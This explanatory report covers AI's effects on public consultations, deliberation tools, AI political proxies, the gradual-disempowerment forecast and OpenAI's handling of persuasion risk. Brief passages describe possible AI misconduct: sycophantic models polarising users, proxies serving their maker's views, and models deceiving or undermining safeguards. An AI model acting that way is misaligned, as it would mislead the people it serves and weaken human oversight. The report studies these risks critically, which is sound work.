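Ignoring the comments would often be illegal. It would also favour those who can influence the decision in other ways, such as a gas company that can ask for a meeting, over a tenant with a faulty boiler who probably can't.

From a random sample of 2,000 comments, the office could estimate the share of all comments that oppose the rule to within about two percentage points. But that estimate would describe only the comments received, nine-tenths of which came from the campaign. A consultation is also supposed to tell the agency things it doesn't know, and a sample can miss these. If one nurse writes that the rule would shut down her clinic's heating, staff have a 10 percent chance of seeing her comment. If ten people independently make the same point, the chance that staff see at least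 one of their comments rises to 65 percent.

The AI filter in the table catches 99 percent of the campaign's comments but also discards 15 percent of the ordinary ones, leaving 1,880 to read. A gentler filter that caught 90 percent and wrongly discarded only 5 percent would leave 3,700, almost twice what staff can manage. To meet its deadline, the office has to discard comments from 300 real people, who may never find out. These people are unlikely to be a random sample. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues found that the AI detectors of the time flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors may be fairer, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research showing that light editing still defeats detection, so a filter may catch honest amateurs more reliably than professional campaigners.

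An office could instead have an LLM summarise all 20,000 comments without discarding any, though the summary can still leave out some people's views. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that AI tools can lose minority views and may handle comments in less common languages badly.

Identity checks work only against forgery. In the table, the check deters a fifth of genuine commenters. If the campaign mostly used forged names and only 400 of its comments get through, staff can read all the remaining comments. If its 18,000 supporters are real, 14,400 of them complete the check, and the office is almost as overloaded as before, while 400 ordinary commenters have given up. Kelly Hickler, a planner who spoke to Planning Magazine, suggests lighter checks, such as asking for a postcode, because people who fear a data leak may not comment. But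 a postcode is easy to invent, and a campaign with a mailing list already has thousands of real ones. The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal.

A flood of submissions from one group may also provoke others to send their own. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare officials' attention to a congested road. Each group gains by sending more if the others don't, but when they all do, everyone waits longer. Agencies may then respond with more complicated forms or paid priority service, which suit organisations with staff to deal with them.

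### Easier writing and wider access

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepts that AI helps people draft comments, prepare testimony and request information, and that this may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. Well-funded interests have always had professionals to do this work. Hannah and Paul George, from Kent in England, spent hundreds of hours on the planning process when they opposed converting a nearby building into a mosque. They then created Objector, a service that scans a planning application for grounds to object, ranks them, and writes an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee.

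In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that LLMs had helped write about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas with less education, which is encouraging because political participation usually rises with education. But these were consumer complaints rather than comments on policy, and the researchers couldn't tell who would have stayed silent without an LLM.

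Making submissions easier to write can still make political voice less equal. Objector serves people who live near a proposed development and oppose it. The families who would move into the new homes don't yet know that they would, so they won't use a chatbot to write in support. If the groups that already dominate consultations adopt AI first, they could gain even more influence, even though the tools are open to everyone.

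An agency can't distinguish wider access from overload by reading the comments, and both can occur at once, as they would with a thousand honest letters about a bus route. It can, however, find out whether it has heard from more people or only received more text. In the South Coast district, a few days of phone calls would have settled much of what people were still arguing about a year later. If the district had picked 200 names at random and reached 150 of them, it would have known, to within about eight percentage points, what share of the named senders would deny sending a message. If it had also asked whether they had ever commented before, it would have learned whether the campaign brought in new participants.

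California's governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. The law provides that AI systems don't count as people under the state's rules on open meetings, public records and consultations. It also bans anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person took part. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

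That test is sensible for one person who sends a thousand comments, but it doesn't affect large campaigns in which each person sends only one. The ban also doesn't cover names forged without AI, so if CiviClick's denial is true, it wouldn't have applied to the campaign that inspired the law. The law lets agencies check submissions with the detection tools that another state law requires AI developers to provide, but the committee describes those tools as recognising AI-made images, audio and video, so they wouldn't help with emails. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would put up barriers without doing much about fraud. Lawmakers later added the explicit permission to use AI for one's own comments, which answers part of the objection about barriers but not the one about fraud.

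### Consultations that don't count letters

Some public bodies have tried to make the volume of submissions matter less. Polis, an open-source opinion-mapping tool best known from its use in Taiwan, shows participants short statements and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that all the groups accept. A statement's score is roughly the product of the agreement rates in each group.

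Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. Statement A has the support of 90 percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small one, so it scores 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). Statement B has the support of 70 and 65 percent, so it scores about 0.46. Statement B wins, although fewer people support it overall (69 percent, against 76 percent for A). Adding text or votes on one side has little effect. If a campaign adds 10,000 fake members to the large group, all in favour of A, A's score rises only to 0.20, because the small group still dislikes it.

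A cleverer campaign would attack the small group. Two thousand fake accounts that voted like the group's members on everything except statement A could outvote the 200 real people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that tools like Polis therefore still need a way to prove that each participant is a real person, which brings back the drawbacks of identity checks. Participants are also self-selected. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on Polis about the area's future. Turnout was unusually high for a local consultation, but most residents still didn't take part.

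Randomly selected panels are much harder to flood. Organisers draw names from the population, often adjusting the draw so that the panel matches the population by age, sex and education, and pay members to study a question and make recommendations. Nobody can volunteer, so 20,000 emails have no effect on who is selected. But citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), and everyone else has to trust strangers to speak for them. A good panel comes close to the equal voice that Schlozman, Verba and Brady ask for, but the nurse with the heating problem can't use it to report the problem unless she is invited.

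AI might let many more people deliberate. The best-known test is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a British political question. One LLM drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picked the statement with the broadest predicted support. Members criticised it, and the system revised it.

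In the experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. They also rated it clearer and less biased, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The results held in an online assembly chosen to resemble the UK population. However, the preference was small, and the human mediators were participants rather than trained facilitators. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The OECD is also concerned that AI consensus statements may settle on a bland middle position that hides real conflict.

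Enríquez and colleagues argue for going much further, with LLMs prompting people to reflect before they post, summarising thousands of contributions and keeping discussions civil. These tasks now require trained staff, whereas LLMs would add little cost per participant. They concede that summaries often underrepresent minority viewpoints, and that a sycophantic model could make people's views more extreme. Practical experience is also limited so far, as 32 of the 50 uses of AI in citizen participation that the OECD examined were pilots or one-off projects. Software also cannot stop an authority from ignoring the result of an excellent deliberation.

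### Letting an AI speak or vote for you

Citizens who find reading and writing too time-consuming could let AI participate in politics for them. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes hypothetical AI systems that learn a person's political views and act on them. The mildest version would only advise people how to vote, so that they could deal with hundreds of ballot questions instead of a few. A stronger version, which Schneier and Sanders call far more speculative, would vote on people's behalf and consult them only when it was unsure. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and pass laws together.

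The attraction of a proxy is that it would represent people who now have little say. Turnout is often lower among poorer citizens, and a proxy would not take up its owner's free time. Ballot questions could also offer many options rather than a yes or no, since a proxy could negotiate over details that few voters have time to study.

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that a proxy could misunderstand its owner, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. They suggest that it could check its guesses with its owner and learn how often to ask. This would help more with mistakes that differ from person to person, which largely cancel out across an electorate, than with mistakes that everyone's proxy makes in the same direction. Suppose a million voters rely on the same model, and on one question it wrongly changes 30,000 of their votes, or 3 percent, from no to yes. The margin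 would shift by 60,000 votes, or six percentage points, and few of the owners would notice. The largest chatbot campaign in the persuasion estimates had less than a third of that effect after a month.

Better software can't answer the objection that people form many of their political preferences by arguing, listening and having to defend what they think, rather than holding a complete set for a machine to discover. Schneier and Sanders worry that citizens who leave this process to their proxies could lose the ability to do it, or come to accept the proxy's account of their views as their own. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help people understand an issue and make their case, but not to take over the responsibilities of citizenship.

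If a model can predict how residents would answer a consultation, governments might be tempted to use it instead of consulting them, which could save months. The OECD thinks tools that simulate citizens will probably be available soon, and insists that they must not replace the duty to involve real ones. A simulation is limited to what its data already indicate about people like the nurse, so the agency wouldn't learn from it that her clinic has a gas boiler.

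## Automation of work and citizens' bargaining power

Whether an official acts on 20,000 emails or ignores them depends partly on what she stands to lose. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes, serve in the armed forces and obey the law without constant supervision. If AI removed much of that need, citizens could keep every channel of political voice and still have less to bargain with. This is a forecast about AI that is more capable and more widely used than today's, and there is little evidence that automation by AI has reduced citizens' political leverage. But the expectation of job losses may already be lowering trust in democracy, and AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on elections.

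### Why governments need their citizens

The best-known version of this forecast is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. In their account, no AI has to seize power. Companies, officials and consumers keep choosing AI because it is cheaper or better, and people lose influence as a side effect. Applied to the state, the argument has six steps:

1. Governments broadly serve their citizens today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
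2. Citizens keep governments in line deliberately, mainly by voting, and also without trying, because governments depend on their labour, taxes, military service and cooperation.
3. AI could supply much of what citizens now provide, which would weaken both kinds of influence.
4. Where governments already gain from acting against citizens' interests, AI could make them better at it.
5. The same thing would be happening in the economy and in culture, so people couldn't count on either to pull the state back.
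6. If all three drifted far enough, people would permanently lose the power to command resources or influence decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues call this last outcome an existential catastrophe because people without resources might be unable even to feed themselves. They consider the risk substantial, but they argue from reasoning and historical parallels rather than new data. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has *Position* in its title, which means that it argues for a view.

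The argument depends most on the distinction between explicit and implicit control. Suppose a government wants to freeze nurses' pay. Nurses and their supporters can vote against it at the next election, which is explicit control. But ministers also know that if enough nurses resign, wards will close within weeks, so they may never propose the freeze. This implicit control works even if no nurse protests. If machines could run the wards, nurses would lose their implicit control, though they could still vote.

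Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may be the more important of the two, and that people underrate it because "we have never seen its absence". They describe a future state that looks healthy, with less crime, better services and regular elections. Its politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and even tell them what the law is. Citizens still vote, but the vote has little to do with the important decisions.

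This part of the argument is incomplete because votes have force of their own as long as someone enforces the result. A minister who loses an election loses her job, even if the government has little economic need for the people who voted against her. Today, soldiers, police officers and civil servants can refuse to work for a leader who ignores an election, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that an automated security force would not refuse. Whether elections become meaningless therefore depends more on who controls the police and the army than on how many people have jobs. A country could automate most of its office work and still keep people in the posts where a refusal matters.

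### Who pays for the government

Tax is the easiest kind of dependence to measure. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US federal government raised about $5.2 trillion. Roughly half came from individual income tax, a third from payroll taxes, and less than a tenth from corporate income tax. Some individual income tax falls on investments. If we assume that wages account for two-thirds of individual income tax, taxes on work supply about two-thirds of federal revenue.

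The table starts from $100 of today's revenue and moves half of all income from work to the owners of AI systems.

| Scenario | Taxes on work | Taxes on the income that moved | Everything else | Total | Share from work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $66 | $0 | $34 | $100 | 66% |
| Half moves, same tax rate | $33 | $33 | $34 | $100 | 33% |
| Half moves, half the tax rate | $33 | $16.50 | $34 | $83.50 | 40% |

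If AI owners pay the same tax rate as workers did, the government can still afford schools and pensions. Kulveit and colleagues' worry still applies, because a third of tax revenue now comes from a small group of owners instead of tens of millions of workers. If owners pay half that rate, the government also has a sixth less to spend, just when more people need support.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the owners and paying everyone an income, would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who once funded the government would depend on it for income, so it would gain leverage over them just as its reasons for serving them weakened.

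The share of revenue that comes from work is only a rough guide to workers' power, though. Most employees can withhold their work but not their tax, which their employers deduct. A large AI company is in a stronger position because it might be able to move its profits abroad. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that if a state also runs its administration on a few companies' models, it will come to depend on those companies as it once depended on citizens.

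### Strikes, soldiers and the right to vote

Kulveit and colleagues take their history largely from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers needed money and men for war and so had to bargain with their subjects. On this view, states also extended political rights and built schools partly because they needed motivated soldiers and educated workers.

Some cases fit well. In April 1893, Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote, and within days parliament gave every adult man at least one vote, with two or three for richer and better-educated men. In 1918, Britain extended the vote to millions of working-class men and to most women over 30, after four years of needing them as soldiers and munitions workers.

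Other cases don't fit this pattern well. A second Belgian general strike, in 1902, failed to win equal votes. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, after a petition campaign. Swiss women worked and paid taxes for generations but couldn't vote in national elections until 1971. The economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no political rights. Between about 1890 and 1908, Southern states took the vote away from most Black citizens while still relying on their labour.

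People whom a state or an economy needs have bargaining power only if they can withhold what they provide, which usually means they can organise and the authorities can't simply force them to work. A state's need for its people can also lead it to control them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite work by Agustina Paglayan that traces public schooling partly to rulers' wish to teach obedience after violent unrest.

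This history is mostly about how people won rights, while the forecast is about whether they would keep the rights they already have once their leverage fades. Better evidence on that question comes from states and groups in which people already lack leverage.

### Oil states and pensioners

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its population. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that such states consistently have weaker democratic accountability. If rich democracies came to get most of their income from AI profits, their accountability might weaken too.

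Resource income does not consistently make countries more autocratic. Norway, which discovered oil in 1969, is still one of the world's most democratic countries, while Saudi Arabia, which discovered it in 1938, is still an absolute monarchy. Both political systems predated the oil, which suggests that a windfall may mostly preserve the system already in place. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for resource income to increase autocracy. Norway also saves much of its oil money and taxes its citizens heavily, so its government never became fully independent of them.

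Oil-funded states are an incomplete test of the theory, because oil income replaces only tax revenue. Norway still needs Norwegians to work as teachers, nurses, police officers and civil servants. A state funded by AI might need far fewer of them, and no existing country provides evidence of what would happen then.

Pensioners are a more hopeful comparison. Most of them don't work, many live largely on state payments, and politicians are notoriously afraid of angering them. In the 2024 US election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over reported voting, compared with less than half of those under 25. Andrea Campbell argued in her 2003 book *How Policies Make Citizens* that Social Security, the US state pension, helped create this political power by giving older people an income, free time and a benefit to defend. Kulveit and colleagues predict nearly the opposite for people who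 depend on the state.

But pensioners have advantages that a whole population without work would lack. They paid in for decades, so the public sees their pensions as earned. They also have allies in workers, whom the state needs, and who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. If everyone lived on payments funded by AI, recipients would have no such allies. However, they would make up the entire electorate, so a party that cut the payments would almost certainly lose, as long as elections still decided who governs.

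### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios portray people as too passive. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process. He expects large-scale displacement would produce organised resistance, as it did when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also thinks whom the public blames for lay-offs will matter more than the real cause.

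Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that companies which profit from AI will use their wealth to influence both policy and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grow. They also expect competition between countries to put states at a disadvantage if they give up some of AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence. Those states could fall behind others that don't, and the most powerful countries could end up being those whose people have the least say.

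Jedlička replies that countries will not all follow the same path. He thinks the European Union may absorb the shock better than the United States because of its tradition of workers' rights and social security, and that the Chinese Communist Party could use its control over the economy to soften the disruption. The European example supports his point, but the Chinese one doesn't, because a government that manages automation smoothly without asking its citizens has not preserved their influence.

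Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but not that they would succeed. Of his examples, the machine-breakers lost, while the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that workers' leverage comes from being needed, resistance is most likely to succeed while employers still depend on the people resisting.

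Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also argue that AI could differ from earlier machines because it could weaken people's economic, ideological, political and military leverage at the same time. In the past, people who lost economic power could often fall back on other kinds, such as mass movements or the army's reliance on conscripts. They concede that autonomous weapons are still largely in development, so the military part of the argument is the most speculative.

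### What has happened to jobs

The effects on employment so far are much smaller than the forecast requires. Armin Granulo, one of the researchers who presented a study of AI and democracy in January 2026, said then that AI's actual impact on the labour market was still limited, according to LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026). In November, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) described the long-term effects on employment as gradually accumulating. Its most pressing concerns were instead crime, the integrity of information and the security of critical systems.

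Two American studies from 2025 show that AI can have a limited effect on employment overall but a larger one on particular groups of workers. Yale University's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption across the whole labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford used payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work.

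The two findings are compatible. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and their employment fell 13 percent relative to other people's, which doesn't mean that 13 percent of them lost their jobs to AI. Employers could have hired fewer beginners for other reasons, though the Stanford team tried to rule out shocks to particular firms.

Neither study measured bargaining power, which could change before employment does. If a company can credibly threaten to replace its call-centre staff with AI, the staff may accept a lower pay offer, which won't appear in employment figures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, which in the United States has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. They also suggest measuring how much income AI generates and how many major corporate decisions it makes. Tracking the outcomes of strikes in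 exposed occupations would also be useful. A developer's tests of a single model can't detect any of these changes, which would be one difficulty for a risk framework that tried to cover labour displacement.

### What losing a job does to participation

Unemployed people have more free time for politics but usually participate less. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. They found that the villagers borrowed fewer library books and withdrew from clubs and political life. Steven Rosenstone found in 1982 that unemployed Americans were less likely to vote, and argued that people in financial trouble spend their energy on getting by.

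The reasons Brady and colleagues gave for political inactivity (people can't take part, don't want to, or weren't asked) help explain this. Many people learn at work how to run a meeting or write a persuasive letter, and colleagues and unions invite them to vote, march or sign petitions. Someone who loses her job may therefore lose her income, a place to practice these skills, and contact with people who would ask her to take part.

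High unemployment can raise turnout among people who have not lost their jobs. Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky reported in 2014 that turnout in US elections tends to rise with the local unemployment rate, perhaps because people who still have jobs worry about the economy and blame the government. If AI puts a tenth of a town's workers out of a job, those workers might vote less while their neighbours vote more. Total turnout could then rise while political voice becomes less equal.

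It is uncertain how well these findings apply to AI. An unemployed lawyer already knows how to write to an official, and a chatbot can help a former warehouse worker do it. But neither the lawyer's skills nor the chatbot's help would replace the colleagues who used to ask them to take part in politics.

### Does fear of automation put people off politics?

People may react to automation long before it reaches them. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) used survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. More respondents thought AI destroys jobs than thought it creates them. Those who saw it as replacing workers were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for differences in politics, background and attitudes to technology.

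A survey can't show whether expecting AI to replace workers lowers trust in democracy, since people who already distrust the government may also expect the worst from AI. The researchers therefore ran experiments with 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US. Participants read about a future in which AI either replaces workers or creates jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

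This is good evidence that such messages can change attitudes, but the experiments compared a gloomy future with a cheerful one, so the cheerful one may have raised trust as much as the gloomy one lowered it. They also measured only how willing people said they were to take part in the politics of AI, not whether anyone stopped voting, although LMU Munich's summary says that political participation declines.

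A larger experiment suggests a different conclusion. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the 2024 US election. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictional politician, while a control group read none. In the control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table shows how each statement changed the last two figures.

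| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene (percentage points) | Willing to sign a petition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign the petition, while the pessimistic one made people want government action but no more willing to petition for it. If talk of job losses generally put people off politics, the pessimistic statement should have reduced willingness to sign the most. The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. People can lose trust in democracy and still sign a petition, and someone who has just read that AI will create jobs may see no need for one.

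Neither study provides much evidence about lasting behaviour. About 43 percent of all participants in Battiston and colleagues' experiment said they would sign, but only around 3 percent of the sample did so on the petition website, and the researchers couldn't tell which statement those people had read. In a follow-up survey about two months later, the statements' effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Battiston and colleagues plausibly suggest that parties' silence about AI could leave voters feeling unrepresented and discourage them from taking part, but their experiment didn't test this.

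Fear of automation may also change what people demand rather than whether they demand anything. In a survey in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 percent of respondents thought that AI replaces workers' skills and harms the economy, while 33.5 percent thought it complements them. The first group favoured taxing and regulating AI, but also restricting immigration. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that, among 1,498 people in the UK, older workers who valued their job's contribution to the community were more supportive of redistribution if they feared that AI would replace them. These are correlations, but they fit Jedlička's view that the political effect of lay-offs depends on whom people blame. Workers who blame immigrants for job losses caused by AI still take part in politics, but their votes will put no pressure on the companies that automated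 their jobs.

### What AI money can buy

While some people lose leverage, others may gain it. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, so does the ability to pay for campaigns, lobbyists and research institutes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies use wealth to obtain favourable rules, which then increase their wealth. Jedlička imagines another source of influence, a bloc of "AI-loyalists" (employees, suppliers and investors whose livelihoods depend on the industry) who would vote to protect it without being paid to.

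The 2026 midterms gave an early indication of how much money AI companies and their investors put into politics. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) that opposed state-by-state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are separate from what campaigns spent on advertisements made with AI.

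A million citizens would each have to give $100 to match Leading the Future's opening commitments. That is a serious inequality of political voice by Schlozman, Verba and Brady's standard, but it isn't unique to AI, since oil, finance and cryptocurrency companies have long spent heavily on politics too. Most of Leading the Future's donors also made at least part of their fortunes before AI had automated many jobs. The spending therefore shows that AI wealth is entering politics, but not that this wealth comes from replacing workers.

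The money's influence is harder to estimate. Donors often support candidates who would have won anyway, and advertising changes few votes in a well-publicised contest. Anthropic's donation also shows that the industry is divided, though voters unhappy with both sides have no comparable fund. Money probably matters most in party primaries, where few people vote and candidates are less well known.

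Leading the Future's first public target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's main AI safety bill. Early advertisements against him attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and its contracts with immigration authorities, and contained little about AI. Voters could therefore have helped settle a dispute over AI regulation without knowing it existed. If other legislators, who would have known about the dispute, dropped AI bills to avoid similar attacks, spending records would not show it.

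## OpenAI's changing treatment of political persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI committed to testing how persuasive its most capable models were and to withholding any that could sway a whole country until safeguards reduced that ability. In April 2025, it dropped that commitment and said it would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. It again listed election interference as a serious risk in a May 2026 document written to comply with new laws, but set no level of persuasiveness at which it must act.

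### Four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's first frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked four catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act on their own, and persuasion. It graded persuasion by the kind of human persuader a model could replace at almost no cost.

| Level | The model is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reason for the level | If the model still scores this with safeguards |
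|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with a typical person | Like hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce | OpenAI may release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | OpenAI may develop it but not release it |
| Critical | Someone who can get almost anyone to act against their own interests | Could help control nation-states and interfere with democracy | OpenAI may do neither |

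OpenAI planned to score each model twice, first without safeguards and then with them. For the first score, testers would train the model further for the misuse in question and look for the worst it could do. OpenAI would use the second score to decide whether it could release the model. Suggested tests included comparing the model's political articles with articles written by people, giving people a long-running digital "friend" who talked politics, and having the model ask for donations. OpenAI set no pass marks for these tests and printed "X%" in place of the numbers.

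It also included an example in which a newly trained model scores high on persuasion. The company would have to add safeguards that lowered the score to medium before release, and tighten its security so that foreign disinformation groups couldn't steal the unprotected version. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, would recommend the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership would make the decision, and the board could overrule it.

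In its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of the model's text as just inside medium. The model's political articles and chatbot conversations were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached the medium level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A rating one level higher would have blocked a release.

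AI was far more persuasive than ordinary people in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, so current models are well past the definition of medium. It is hard to say when a model would have reached the next level, because nobody has measured a "country-wide change agent" on the same scale. The influence of a president or a famous preacher comes largely from reach and reputation, which an experiment with anonymous text leaves out. OpenAI called its levels speculative.

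The safeguards were also hard to imagine in practice. In OpenAI's illustration, they lowered the quality of a model's political writing from an ordinary op-ed to a low-quality article. A model made to argue badly would be less useful to a propagandist, but also to a student preparing for a debate or a residents' group writing a leaflet. OpenAI even listed get-out-the-vote campaigns, which aim to raise participation, alongside scams and biased journalism as things a medium-level model would help with.

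### Five criteria, applied to an election

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, reduced the tracked risks to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A risk now had to meet five criteria to be tracked. OpenAI stated that persuasion did not fit them, but didn't explain which ones it failed. The table applies the criteria to a campaign that uses chatbots to swing a national election.

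| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does election manipulation meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the model's capability to severe harm | Yes for changed votes, doubtful for severe harm as OpenAI defines it |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only indirectly |
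| Net new | Impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that actor with the tools of 2021 | Yes for small groups, less clearly for large campaigns |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it | Sometimes |

The severity criterion matters most. If a chatbot campaign tricked a million people out of voting, nobody would die and there might be no economic loss, so the harm would not be severe by OpenAI's definition. A government that won power through manipulation could start a war or wreck the economy, but that damage would also depend on many other people's decisions, which makes the causal path hard to establish.

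OpenAI's similar 2023 definition of catastrophic risk covered hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people, but OpenAI still included persuasion then. Its later removal therefore seems to reflect a stricter reading of severity more than a discovery that persuasion was less dangerous than OpenAI had thought.

The risk from political persuasion is only partly measurable, because researchers can test how far a model shifts opinions but not how many people a campaign will get to talk to it. Tests for biological weapons have a milder version of this problem, since excellent laboratory advice from a model isn't enough to produce an attack.

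Whether the harm is new depends on who runs the campaign. The enormous campaign in the earlier estimate of votes involved 250,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, human canvassers would need about 58,000 hours to hold them, or a week's work for roughly 1,500 people. A national party could have organised that in 2021, but a handful of activists or a small foreign agency could not.

The last criterion gives the least clear result. A country can sometimes repeat a tainted vote, as Romania's annulled election shows, but usually the winner takes office and voters wait years for another chance. Changed opinions are easier to remedy, since most of the persuasion effect in the longest follow-up had gone within ten months.

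A risk that failed the criteria could still have become a Research Category, a new label for risks that OpenAI would study without yet setting thresholds. OpenAI left persuasion out but included nuclear and radiological weapons, even though it said nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected specifically to persuasion's exclusion and found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing.

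OpenAI kept parts of the 2023 category under two Research Categories. Long-range autonomy now covers social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), and attempts to undermine safeguards now covers deception by the model itself. OpenAI dropped the part that matters for elections, which was about changing the minds of large numbers of people. Press summaries sometimes still list persuasion as a current category, but OpenAI hasn't tracked it in this framework since April 2025.

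### Would tests before release have helped?

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, lists three other ways of handling persuasion: the Model Spec (its description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that many persuasion risks need solutions from society as a whole, and points to its support for C2PA, a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from, and for state bills on the same subject.

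The experts interviewed in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called it a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, welcomed OpenAI's openness but worried that companies would give a risk lower priority just as their models came close to posing it.

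An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He considered such persuasion difficult to evaluate before a model's release, and more ambiguous than a chemical attack or cyberattack. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, took no clear side and noted that AI's power to persuade in politics was still contested.

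Etzioni was right about the trend. By 2026, AI was beating champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. The experiments that showed this weaken the claim that persuasion is too difficult to test. Chen and colleagues used about 2,700 participants per model. Paying them would cost less than £8,000 at the earlier estimate of £2.80 per conversation. That is very little for a company that spends billions on computing, but recruiting people and analysing the results could delay a release by weeks.

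The anonymous researcher has a stronger point about ambiguity. Almost nobody has a good reason to want help with a nerve agent, but people persuade one another about politics all the time. A high score on a persuasion test wouldn't show whether a model would help a dictator or a food bank, while usage rules can take the purpose into account. But OpenAI could have used both. Test results could have helped it decide which models' political use to watch most closely, even if they never stopped a release.

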